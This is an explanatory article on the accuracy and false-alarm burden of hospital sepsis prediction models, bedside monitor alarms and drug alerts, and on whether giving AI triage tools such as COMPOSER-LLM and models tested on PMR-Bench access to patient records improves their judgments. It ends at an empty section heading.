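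The mix of patients affects the result at least as much. In 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Giving them low scores can raise a model's AUROC a good deal, but staff already know that most of them are not very ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. At the best-balanced threshold for that group, the model would flag 36% of patients, and about one in five of those flagged would have sepsis.

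Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test. Excluding scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, and they concluded that version 2 does not have version 1's problem. This is partly because they time Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotic, so the 0.89 already excluded those scores. The 0.89 is still encouraging, because version 2 reached it without them.

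Lactate orders often come earlier, and when the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. The model may not have been relying on the order, though, because a measure that summarizes PPV across all thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That rise suggests the remaining patients were a sicker group in which sepsis was more common and harder to pick out.

Even an alert that accurately predicts when a patient will meet the definition of sepsis may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centers read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert four hours before that point would come three hours after they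 would have started treatment. The real gap is probably smaller, because clinicians reading a case description can concentrate on one patient and may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy shift. The gap is still a good reason to measure lead time against clinicians' actions, as Wong and colleagues did, as well as against a definition.

### Do patients do better with sepsis alerts?

Wong and colleagues did not measure version 2's effect on deaths. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports deaths after a health system made Epic's model visible to clinicians in August 2024. Over the next four months, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% that a statistical model predicted from earlier patients. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted.

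The drop in deaths is probably too large for the alerts to explain all of it. In the four systems Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for 46% of deaths in the hospital. If the share was similar here, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly three-quarters of all deaths among sepsis patients to account for the whole drop. More likely, the later patients were less sick in ways the prediction did not capture, or other care improved too.

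The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) comes from Johns Hopkins University and is sold by Bayesian Health. A 2022 study by Adams, Henry and colleagues covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Among patients who had not yet received antibiotics when the alert came, it compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. An alert has the most to add in these cases. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alert.

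That comparison shows that a prompt response is associated with better survival, but it includes no patients without alerts. Clinicians may respond faster when a ward is well staffed or when the signs of sepsis are clear, and patients in either situation might do better anyway. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but they could use only what was in the record.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared TREWS in April 2026 for adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis (FDA, 2026). An earlier device, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, is only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. But TREWS's 115 inputs include medicines, procedures and requests for specialists, so its intended use doesn't by itself show that it works before clinicians suspect sepsis. A buyer would need its results from before the first order,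 as in Kamran's test.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego built COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis and alerts nurses in two emergency departments. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared sepsis patients from before and after the launch, 6,217 in all. Deaths in the hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative drop of 17%. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of early sepsis treatments rose by 5 percentage points.

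This is encouraging because the measured change in care fits how an alert should work. But the period before the launch covered almost two years of the pandemic, and the period after it lasted less than five months. The study had no randomized comparison group, so the researchers had to use earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

The strongest evidence comes from a much simpler alert. In the SCREEN trial, Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced electronic sepsis screening in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The trial included about 60,000 patients. Until a ward's turn came, the software calculated alerts but hid them from staff. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had a 15% lower risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

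Every ward started without alerts and ended with them, so the patients on wards with alerts came later on average. The trial also ran through the first part of the pandemic. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis adjusted for changes over time. The wards began using alerts in random order, which helps with this adjustment because at most points in the trial some wards had alerts while others did not.

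The SCREEN alert used a score called qSOFA, which counts three signs: fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and reduced alertness. The score doesn't include doctors' orders, so it can't rise just because a doctor has ordered a test or a drug. In the 12 hours after an alert, patients on wards where staff could see it were 30% more likely to have a lactate test and about twice as likely to have an order for intravenous fluids. So for at least some patients, the alert led to care that clinicians would not otherwise have given so soon. Wong and colleagues describe Epic's version 2 as more accurate than qSOFA, but nobody has yet tested version 2 in a trial of this kind.

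## What happens when most alarms are false?

At the thresholds that Wong and colleagues chose for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, depending on the health system. Nurses and doctors who answer such alerts learn how often the alerts are right. If most are false, staff develop alarm fatigue and give later alerts less attention, including the true ones, which look the same on the screen. A low PPV therefore takes up staff time and also weakens their response to true alerts.

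Laboratory experiments support this account. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, a study of nurses at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, cites experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond to them more slowly. One experiment concerned probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true.

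Suppose staff behave this way at the invented clinic, where the system flags 16 of 20 urgent messages along with 98 others, a PPV of 14%. If staff act promptly on 14% of flags and can't tell which are true, they reach about 2 of the urgent patients in time. A stricter system might flag only 10 of the urgent messages, along with 10 others. Staff would then act promptly on half the flags and reach 5 urgent patients, even though this system misses more urgent messages. This is an extreme case, because real staff usually have other clues to which alarms are true.

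Fatigue may also come from having too many alerts at once. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 1.27 million reminders that record software showed to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance fell by another 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, which counts against the idea that clinicians simply get used to a particular reminder, but they may already have learned to distrust reminders in general.

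### How often are bedside alarms false?

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent text messages. The audible ones came to 187 a day for each occupied bed. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms that each warned of one of six heart rhythm problems, and found that 88.8% were false. One patient set off 45% of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

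An alarm can also be true and need no response. In the Philadelphia study, researchers filmed 40 children and judged each alarm from the video and the monitor data. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms for clinical conditions correctly reported the child's state, but only 12.9% led to action or should have done so. On the general ward, the figures were 39% and 1.0%. The distinction between false alarms and true alarms that need no response may partly explain why published rates differ. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports false-alarm rates of 86% to 99.5%, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count in which only 15.3% were false.

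The Philadelphia researchers also timed how long nurses took to respond to 647 alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. They grouped these by the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action:

| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
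| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the median response was no slower after 80 or more such alarms than after a few, but the slow responses became much slower. Nurses reached three-quarters of the alarms within 18 minutes in the quietest group and within 58 minutes in the noisiest. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how sick the children were. A nurse might also reasonably take longer to respond to an alarm for a restless baby she has just checked.

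A later study at the same hospital suggests that nurses often know which alarms matter. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm needed action. They also responded faster to children on the complex care service and to those with no family at the bedside. So some of what looks like fatigue is probably good judgment based on knowing the patient. A nurse covering a colleague's patients knows them less well. Response times also grew slightly longer with each hour of the shift.

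Patients can die when this judgment fails. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest in 2010. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the FDA. That total may include deaths from broken or wrongly set alarms, and it can't be converted to a death rate without the number of patients monitored.

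Evidence on wearable and other continuous monitors used outside intensive care is more mixed. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, such as staff ignoring alarms or turning them off. But in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, Pan, Dowding and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that such systems can keep alarms at an acceptable level and satisfy their users, though alarm fatigue persists.

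### Why do doctors override nearly every pop-up?

Alerts in the patient record usually appear as pop-ups, which clinicians can accept or override. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override does not prove fatigue, because the clinician may have a good reason for it. But in Alabama, clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, so the severity of the warning seems to have made little difference. Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often expect the false alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past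 them.

Distrust of one kind of alert can spread to others. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including 15 clinicians who receive the alerts. The clinicians rarely found that sepsis pop-ups were accurate or gave them new information. They said that after many false alerts they lost trust and overrode most pop-ups, appropriate or not. The sample was small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to take part.

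### One sepsis model, two counts of its false alerts

Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals in the Boston area from August to October 2024. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not affect care. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalizations (3.3%), a total that includes emergency visits. They used the standard version, without tuning it to local patients, and a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

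The first analysis counted each hospitalization once. It used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

They then judged the predictions every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Averaged over the hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

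Suppose a man spends four days in the hospital without developing sepsis, and his score is above the threshold at 30 of the hourly checks. The first method counts one false alert and the second counts 30. If another patient develops sepsis on her third day, the first method leaves out any false alerts from her first day, while the second includes them.

Short visits also make the first result look better. The median stay was 4.7 hours without sepsis and 6.8 days with it, so many patients without sepsis went home before the model had much chance to raise a false alert. The hourly method stops counting these patients when they leave, so later hours test the model on people sick enough to stay, among whom future sepsis cases are harder to pick out.

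The hourly count is closer to a nurse's experience, because she has to deal with each alert when it appears. But that count makes the score look somewhat worse than it is. An alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false even if it would have been useful, and a score that stays high for six hours counts as six alerts. The standard version may also perform worse than a tuned one. With locally tuned models and a 12-hour window, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 when they evaluated every prediction, but the PPV was still only 3% to 5%.

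Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a set time. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing, because an early false alert can hide a later true one. Suppose a woman arrives at noon with a fast pulse from dehydration, and her score of 30 triggers an alert. A nurse finds no sign of infection and dismisses it, but the software stays muted until 8 p.m. At 4 p.m. an infection begins to push her score up to 60, and at 9 p.m. she meets the definition of sepsis. The mute has cut the staff's warning from five hours to one.

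The mute is especially harmful early in a stay. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours. A mute that starts on arrival can therefore cover much of the time when sepsis is most likely to begin. The simulation can't show whether the nurse who saw the noon alert would have watched the woman more closely, so staff may do better than the 0.53 suggests.

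### How much of a shift do the alerts take?

The same PPV can mean very different amounts of work, depending on how often the system alerts. The number of alerts per shift is the number of patients, times the number of checks per patient, times the share of checks that raise an alert. Multiplying that by the PPV gives the number of true alerts.

Assume that a ward nurse has five patients for 12 hours and that the software checks each of them hourly. Two percent of checks raise a sepsis alert, in line with the later rate at the Boston-area hospitals, and 4% of alerts are correct (the PPV). Looking at the chart and the patient takes five minutes per alert. An intensive care nurse has two patients for 12 hours and hears alarms at the San Francisco rate. Assume that 10% of these alarms need action and that every alarm takes a minute to check.

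| | Sepsis alerts, ward nurse | Monitor alarms, intensive care nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per shift | 1.2 | 187 |
| Alerts that matter | 1 every 21 shifts | 19 per shift |
| Minutes spent checking per shift | 6 | 187 |
| Minutes spent on alerts that don't matter | 5.8 | 168 |

The intensive care nurse spends nearly three hours on alarms that require no action. In total, alarms take up about a quarter of her shift, less than the 35% of working time that *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives for responding to alarms.

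The ward nurse can easily spare six minutes per shift for sepsis alerts, but true ones are so rare that she may stop expecting them. If she works three shifts a week, she gets about one true sepsis alert every seven weeks, along with 24 false ones. She will also get other kinds of alert, and ten kinds with the same numbers would take an hour per shift.

In practice, clinicians seem to spend far less than five minutes on a pop-up. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours, or just under five seconds each. At five minutes each, they would have taken more than 4,400 hours. Many of those pop-ups needed no investigation, but five seconds is not enough to check a patient for sepsis.

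### What do the usual remedies give up?

A higher threshold misses more true cases, and it can miss a larger share in some groups than in others. At the threshold of 25, the model in Tuttle's study flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but fewer than 1% of those under 34. It caught 67% of the sepsis cases in the older group and only 35% in the younger one. Raising the threshold for everyone would spare staff many false alerts about older patients, but the model would miss even more of the young patients with sepsis. Separate thresholds for each age group could help, but these hospitals had only 54 sepsis cases among the youngest patients, which is little data for setting a threshold for that group.

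For some bedside alarms, a stricter rule does little harm. Drew and colleagues analyzed 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. Only 25 lasted at least 10 seconds, including all 12 that lasted 30 seconds or more, which were life-threatening. Waiting 10 seconds before sounding the alarm would have removed 85% of these alarms and kept those 12. Waiting 30 seconds would be dangerous, because all 12 were cardiac arrests.

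Ancker's results are a good argument for silencing repeats, which made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts for a typical clinician. For sepsis alerts, the mute could end early if the score rose well above the level the nurse had dismissed. In the example, the woman's jump from 30 to 60 would then reach the nurse at 4 p.m. But staff would also see some of the false alerts that the mute had blocked.

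Tiered alerts interrupt staff only for the most serious warnings and show the rest less prominently. Khan and Schnipper cite research in which clinicians accepted more of the severe and moderate drug-interaction alerts after a hospital tiered them. However, staff may overlook a true warning in a lower tier. Someone also has to agree to downgrade alerts, and at Brigham and Women's the people responsible for safety worried more about missed warnings than false ones. The hospital retired at most two alerts a month from a pool of thousands. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that the evidence for tiering comes from single-site studies.

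A hospital can also have a remote nurse screen the alerts, as Kaiser Permanente Northern California does for its deterioration alert. Suppose she receives 25 alerts, one of them true, and passes on 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. Bedside staff then get about 6 alerts instead of 25, and the PPV rises from 4% to 16%. At five minutes per alert, she spends about two hours for each true alert she receives. Screening also delays the warning and loses one true alert in ten. She may become fatigued too, since she sees all 24 false alerts, but reading alerts is her main job and she has the chart in front of her.

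Bedside screening adds work for nurses. At Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, sepsis alerts kept coming back when nurses did not complete the screening form as the software required, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*.

### False alarms that a known fact would have prevented

These remedies mostly deal with alarms after the software has misjudged the patient, but staff often already know a fact that would have prevented the mistake. One patient in San Francisco had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The monitor gave 15,296 alarms for that rhythm and 15,433 for a fast heart rate. The fast-rate alarms occurred because the patient's usual rate of 130 to 135 was just above the standard limit of 130. Alarms averaged 211 an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that a nurse could have raised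 the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

Pacemakers caused a similar problem. Monitors can misclassify paced heartbeats as an abnormal rhythm unless someone turns on the pacemaker setting, which was on for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

In Alabama, 70% of the drug-allergy alerts were for patients who had already received the same drug. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received it after the allergy was on record. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. The lower figure is the safer guide, because a dose given before the allergy entry may have caused the recorded reaction. A later dose doesn't by itself show that the patient tolerated the drug, so the software would also need to check that no reaction followed.

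At Mott, routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of sepsis alerts. Clinicians dismiss Epic's alert when they are already evaluating the patient for sepsis, according to *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*. Khan and Schnipper suggest that a doctor could set a personal blood pressure threshold for a patient with severe heart failure whose pressure is always around 90/50. The alert would still need to respond to a further drop, since this patient can get sepsis too.

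Some false alarms are unrelated to the patient's history. Toothbrushing can produce a signal that looks like a deadly heart rhythm, and the monitor needs a cleaner signal from another electrode to distinguish the two.

Clinicians accept many alerts that use relevant facts about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024, with no significant change from year to year. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% of the others.

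## Does access to the patient's record make triage better?

When researchers gave triage systems all or part of the patient's record, the results ranged from a large gain in accuracy to a small loss, even though the record often contains facts that would help. Some of these facts would prevent a false alarm, such as a pacemaker or a drug the patient has tolerated for years. Others would keep a sick patient from waiting too long.

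### Which patients do triage nurses under-rate?

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), a Kaiser Permanente audit, found under-triage in 3.3% of 5,315,176 emergency visits. It gives some idea of what people miss at the triage desk. For example, a patient at the middle level counted as under-triaged if he later needed a life-saving procedure or certain critical medicines. The researchers considered about a third of the under-triage errors clinically meaningful. Nurses gave one of the two highest levels to only 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment.

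The researchers then looked at whether facts already in the record were associated with under-triage. The last column below gives figures adjusted for age, vital signs, hospital and other differences.

| Fact in the record | Visits | Share under-triaged | Adjusted risk of under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care in the past 30 days | 41,512 | 5.7% | 37% higher |
| Insulin or a sulfonylurea (a type of diabetes pill) | 533,872 | 4.7% | 30% higher |
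| Many serious illnesses | 683,360 | 4.4% | 22% higher |
| Blood thinner | 345,323 | 3.8% | 3% higher |
| Medicine that suppresses the immune system | 64,523 | 3.8% | No clear difference |
| Chemotherapy in the past six months | 197,575 | 3.1% | 14% lower |

Basu's 30% figure for "high-risk medicines" applies to diabetes drugs but not to the other medicines in the audit. The chemotherapy result is reassuring for someone like the woman with the sore throat, provided she goes to an emergency department. Patients probably mention chemotherapy at the desk, and nurses know to worry about it.

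Diabetes drugs seem to get less attention. In nearly 12,000 of the under-triaged visits, a patient placed at the middle level later needed a concentrated sugar solution, usually a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, which can both cause low blood sugar. A nurse who saw the drug in the chart could have checked the patient's blood sugar at the desk. Sax and colleagues suggest that the software could alert the nurse to these drugs and to recent intensive care.

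Such a flag would help only a minority of under-triaged patients. At least 84% of under-triaged visits were by patients with neither fact in their record. If the flag lowered both groups' risk of under-triage to that of similar patients, it would have prevented under-triage in about 6,400 of the 176,131 under-triaged visits, or less than 4%. A flag that automatically raised the level of everyone on these diabetes drugs could catch more, but for each visit in that group that nurses under-triaged, there were about 20 that they did not.

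The audit has no data on whether nurses opened the chart, so a nurse may have known about the insulin and still chosen the middle level. One comparison suggests that a fuller record helps. People who were not members of Kaiser's health plan, on whom Kaiser had much less data, were 15% more likely than members to be under-triaged and 10% more likely to be over-triaged. One would expect more errors in both directions if nurses had less information. But non-members may also differ from members in ways the adjustment did not account for.

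### COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis alert that reads the notes

COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model whose launch preceded a drop in deaths, uses only the structured part of the record, such as laboratory results and lists of medicines. It can't use what a doctor has typed about the patient's symptoms or a chest X-ray. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model that reads the notes when COMPOSER is unsure. The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, works as follows:

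1. Every hour, COMPOSER gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is above 0.75, the system alerts the nurse without reading the notes. If it is below 0.5, nothing happens.
3. If the score is in between, the language model checks the notes and imaging reports written so far for about 50 signs, such as fever, black stools or exposure to heat. For each sign, the software finds the five most relevant passages, and the model answers yes or no. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
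4. A calculator uses the answers to rank 19 conditions by probability. One is severe sepsis, and the other 18 can look like it, including heart failure, pancreatitis and alcohol withdrawal.
5. The system alerts the nurse if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

The calculator uses Bayes' rule. For a condition D and the signs found in the notes,

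P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × … ÷ P(signs)

Suppose a man has a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and his notes mention black stools, which can mean bleeding in the gut. Assume that sepsis is three times as common as gut bleeding among patients with these vital signs, but that 60% of those with gut bleeding have black stools and only 2% of those with sepsis do. Given the notes, bleeding is ten times as likely as sepsis (0.60 against 3 × 0.02), although sepsis is more likely based on his vital signs alone.

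Shashikumar and colleagues compared this with COMPOSER alone, which alerts at a score of 0.6. The first row of results below comes from *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM*.

| Patients | COMPOSER alone: sensitivity | COMPOSER alone: PPV | COMPOSER-LLM: sensitivity | COMPOSER-LLM: PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data, September 2023 | 76.7% | 27.2% | 72.8% | 57.3% |
| Later patients, October to December 2023 | 72.9% | 22.6% | 72.1% | 52.9% |
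| Silent live test, May to June 2024 | 70.8% | 25.1% | 70.8% | 58.2% |

The researchers tuned the system on the development data, so the other two rows are better evidence. In the silent test, the system ran in real time in two emergency departments, but staff could not see its alerts. This is a fair test of whether notes help in practice, because doctors often haven't finished them when the system runs. Among 20 patients like those in the test, false alarms in a 12-hour shift would fall from about eight to two. Sensitivity stayed the same, so a stricter threshold can't explain the improvement.

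However, the way the researchers counted alerts favored the new system, which alerts the nurse if sepsis is anywhere in the top five. They counted any such alert as correct if the patient had sepsis, but if the patient didn't, they counted a false alarm only when sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked second for the man with the bleeding gut and his notes included a suspected infection, a nurse would get an alert about him, but it would not count as false. The PPV in real use is therefore probably below 58%.

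A simpler version of the system gives a more reliable estimate because it searched the notes only for signs of sepsis and did not rank other conditions, so the lenient counting rule could not have inflated its results. In the silent test, it had a PPV of 36.3% and a sensitivity of 70.5%. Reading the notes for signs of sepsis added about 11 percentage points to the PPV. Weighing the look-alike conditions seems to have added another 22, but some of that gain comes from the counting rule.

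The notes also contain the doctor's suspicions, which raises the same problem as the orders in Epic's first sepsis model. In an example from the supplement, the model's output listed bacterial infection as suspected because the patient had a high white cell count and a suspected urinary infection. Among patients for whom doctors had ordered both a blood culture and antibiotics, COMPOSER alone had a PPV of 58.4% in the silent test, almost the same as COMPOSER-LLM's PPV for all patients. Much of the gain may therefore come from information in the notes that a doctor suspects an infection.

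Two things count in the system's favor. It made no predictions for patients who had already received antibiotics, so an alert could still have sped up the first dose. Among the patients with both orders, reading the notes raised the PPV from 58.4% to 81.3%. The orders alone can't explain that increase, though the lenient counting may again have contributed to it.

How the system uses the notes also seems to matter. When the same language model, Mixtral 8x7B, was asked directly whether the patient had sepsis, the combined system caught only 34.4% of cases in the later retrospective data, with a PPV of 35.1%. It worked better to have Mixtral find specific facts and let a formula weigh them. Mixtral dates from 2023, though, and a current model might do much better with the direct question.

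Checking the notes can also remove correct alerts. In the same data, the researchers tried sending patients with scores between 0.75 and 0.8 through the check instead of alerting the nurse at once. The PPV rose from 52.9% to 64.5%, but the sensitivity fell from 72.1% to 65.1%, so the check rejected about 7 of every 100 patients with sepsis in the study. All the sensitivities are somewhat too high, because the study included only patients whose score had passed 0.5 at least once. It left out patients with sepsis whose scores stayed lower, who would never have reached the language model.

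### COMPOSER-LLM in daily use

The San Diego hospitals switched from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024, this time with alerts that staff could see. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the periods before and after the switch. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, a larger drop than expected from the earlier trend. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

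This suggests that clinicians found the new alerts more believable, and there was no sign that waiting for notes delayed treatment. It doesn't show that patients did better. Alerts also became more frequent, rising from about 127 a month before the change (2,539 alert events in 20 months, according to the abstract) to about 247 a month after it (1,978 in 8 months). If the PPV had risen from 25% to 58% with the same sensitivity, the number of alerts should have fallen by more than half. The two periods may have differed in the number of patients or in how the hospitals recorded alerts, but the increase is a reason to doubt that false alarms fell as much in practice as in the silent test.

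### A recommendation for the triage nurse

Emergency triage nurses have to decide before most notes exist, so a tool for them has less of the patient's record to use. Taylor and colleagues studied one such tool in three emergency departments of a single American health system and published the results in *NEJM AI*. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, describes how the tool works. It takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, way of arriving and list of active medical problems, and predicts the chances of three outcomes: intensive care or death, emergency surgery, and admission to the hospital. If the chance of either of the first two is high, it recommends one of the two most urgent levels. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose among the other three levels. The nurse sees the recommendation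 within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and can choose a different level.

The study compared visits in the 180 days before and the 180 days after the tool was introduced at each site, 174,648 in total. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) reports that nurses became better at identifying patients who would need critical care. According to the vendor blog iatrox, nurses identified 78.8% of these patients before the tool was introduced and 83.1% after, which means they would miss about 17 in 100 instead of 21. The blog also says the median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

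Nurses also assigned the two least urgent levels more often, in 35.4% of visits, up from 23.9%. If they had only become more or less cautious, they would have done better with either urgent or less urgent patients and worse with the other group. Their improvement with both suggests that they were sorting patients better. But the study had no comparison group, and the rollout ran from May 2021 to April 2023, when the pandemic was changing who came to emergency departments. Some of the researchers also work for Danaher, a diagnostics company.

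The result shows little about the value of the record itself. Of the tool's inputs, a nurse would normally need the chart only for the list of medical problems, and she could ask about those instead. The gain may come mostly from a consistent calculation based on the complaint and vital signs. To find out, the researchers would have to run the tool with and without the problem list.

### Does the chart help a model sort messages?

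Gatto and colleagues ran that kind of comparison for portal messages. In their test, PMR-Bench, a model reads two messages and decides which patient is more urgent. To sort an inbox, it compares every message with every other one and ranks them by how often each is judged more urgent. An inbox of 30 messages requires 435 comparisons. The researchers prefer this method to assigning urgency levels because clinicians disagree about what "urgent" means and many messages would tie at the same level.

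Models can be swayed by the order in which they see the messages, so each comparison runs twice. If P(a, b) is the model's probability that message b is more urgent when it follows message a, the score is

η = P(a, b) − P(b, a)

A positive score means that the model ranks b above a, whichever came first.

To test the value of the record, the researchers used 30 messages that medical experts wrote in the style of real ones. They attached each message to a real patient's anonymized record, which listed age, sex, active problems, recent diagnoses and medicines. Triage nurses and physicians compared the messages and records in pairs and chose the more urgent patient in each. The table shows how often four models agreed with them. A pair is "close" if the two messages ranked near each other in the inbox order based on the clinicians' choices, and "easy" if they ranked far apart.

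| Model | All pairs, without record | All pairs, with record | Easy pairs, without → with | Close pairs, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, trained on the task | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.57 → 0.60 |
| UrgentReward-8B, trained on the task | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.57 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no extra training | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.44 → 0.50 |

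Overall, the record made almost no difference. Gatto and colleagues suggest that MedGemma benefited from the record because its developers had trained it on medical text, that the Qwen-based models (Qwen3-32B and UrgentReward-8B) relied mainly on the message, and that the record distracted GPT-OSS. All the models were instructed to consider each patient's risk factors, so a missing instruction doesn't explain any failure to use the record.

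Three of the four models did better on close pairs when they had the record, including GPT-OSS, which got worse on the rest. The clinicians likewise described using the record as a tie-breaker when two messages seemed about equally urgent. This fits the rule that looking something up is worthwhile only when it could change the decision.

All these differences could be due to chance, though. A change of three points is 13 pairs out of 435, and every pair comes from the same 30 messages, so misjudging one message can make up to 29 comparisons wrong. GPT-OSS also gave only yes-or-no answers, and answering yes in both orders of a pair produced a tie, which counted as wrong. Some of its drop may therefore reflect inconsistency rather than worse medical judgment.

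The test may also underestimate how much a record can help. The experts wrote the messages separately from the records, so the record probably had less bearing on the complaint than a real patient's would. The three trained models had learned the task from only 30 other messages. All four models are from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. Still, a hospital can run models of this kind on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company, which is a common reason for choosing them.

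Some tests instead give the model information that a triage nurse would not have. In an earlier study reported by Healthcare Dive, a language model picked the sicker of two emergency patients in 89% of pairs, using histories taken from emergency department documents. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, point out that those documents were written after triage. By then a doctor had examined the patient, so the 89% doesn't show how well the model would do at triage. The records in PMR-Bench contain only information that a clinic could have before the message arrives, so its lower scores are more realistic in this respect.

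### Details that push sick patients down the queue

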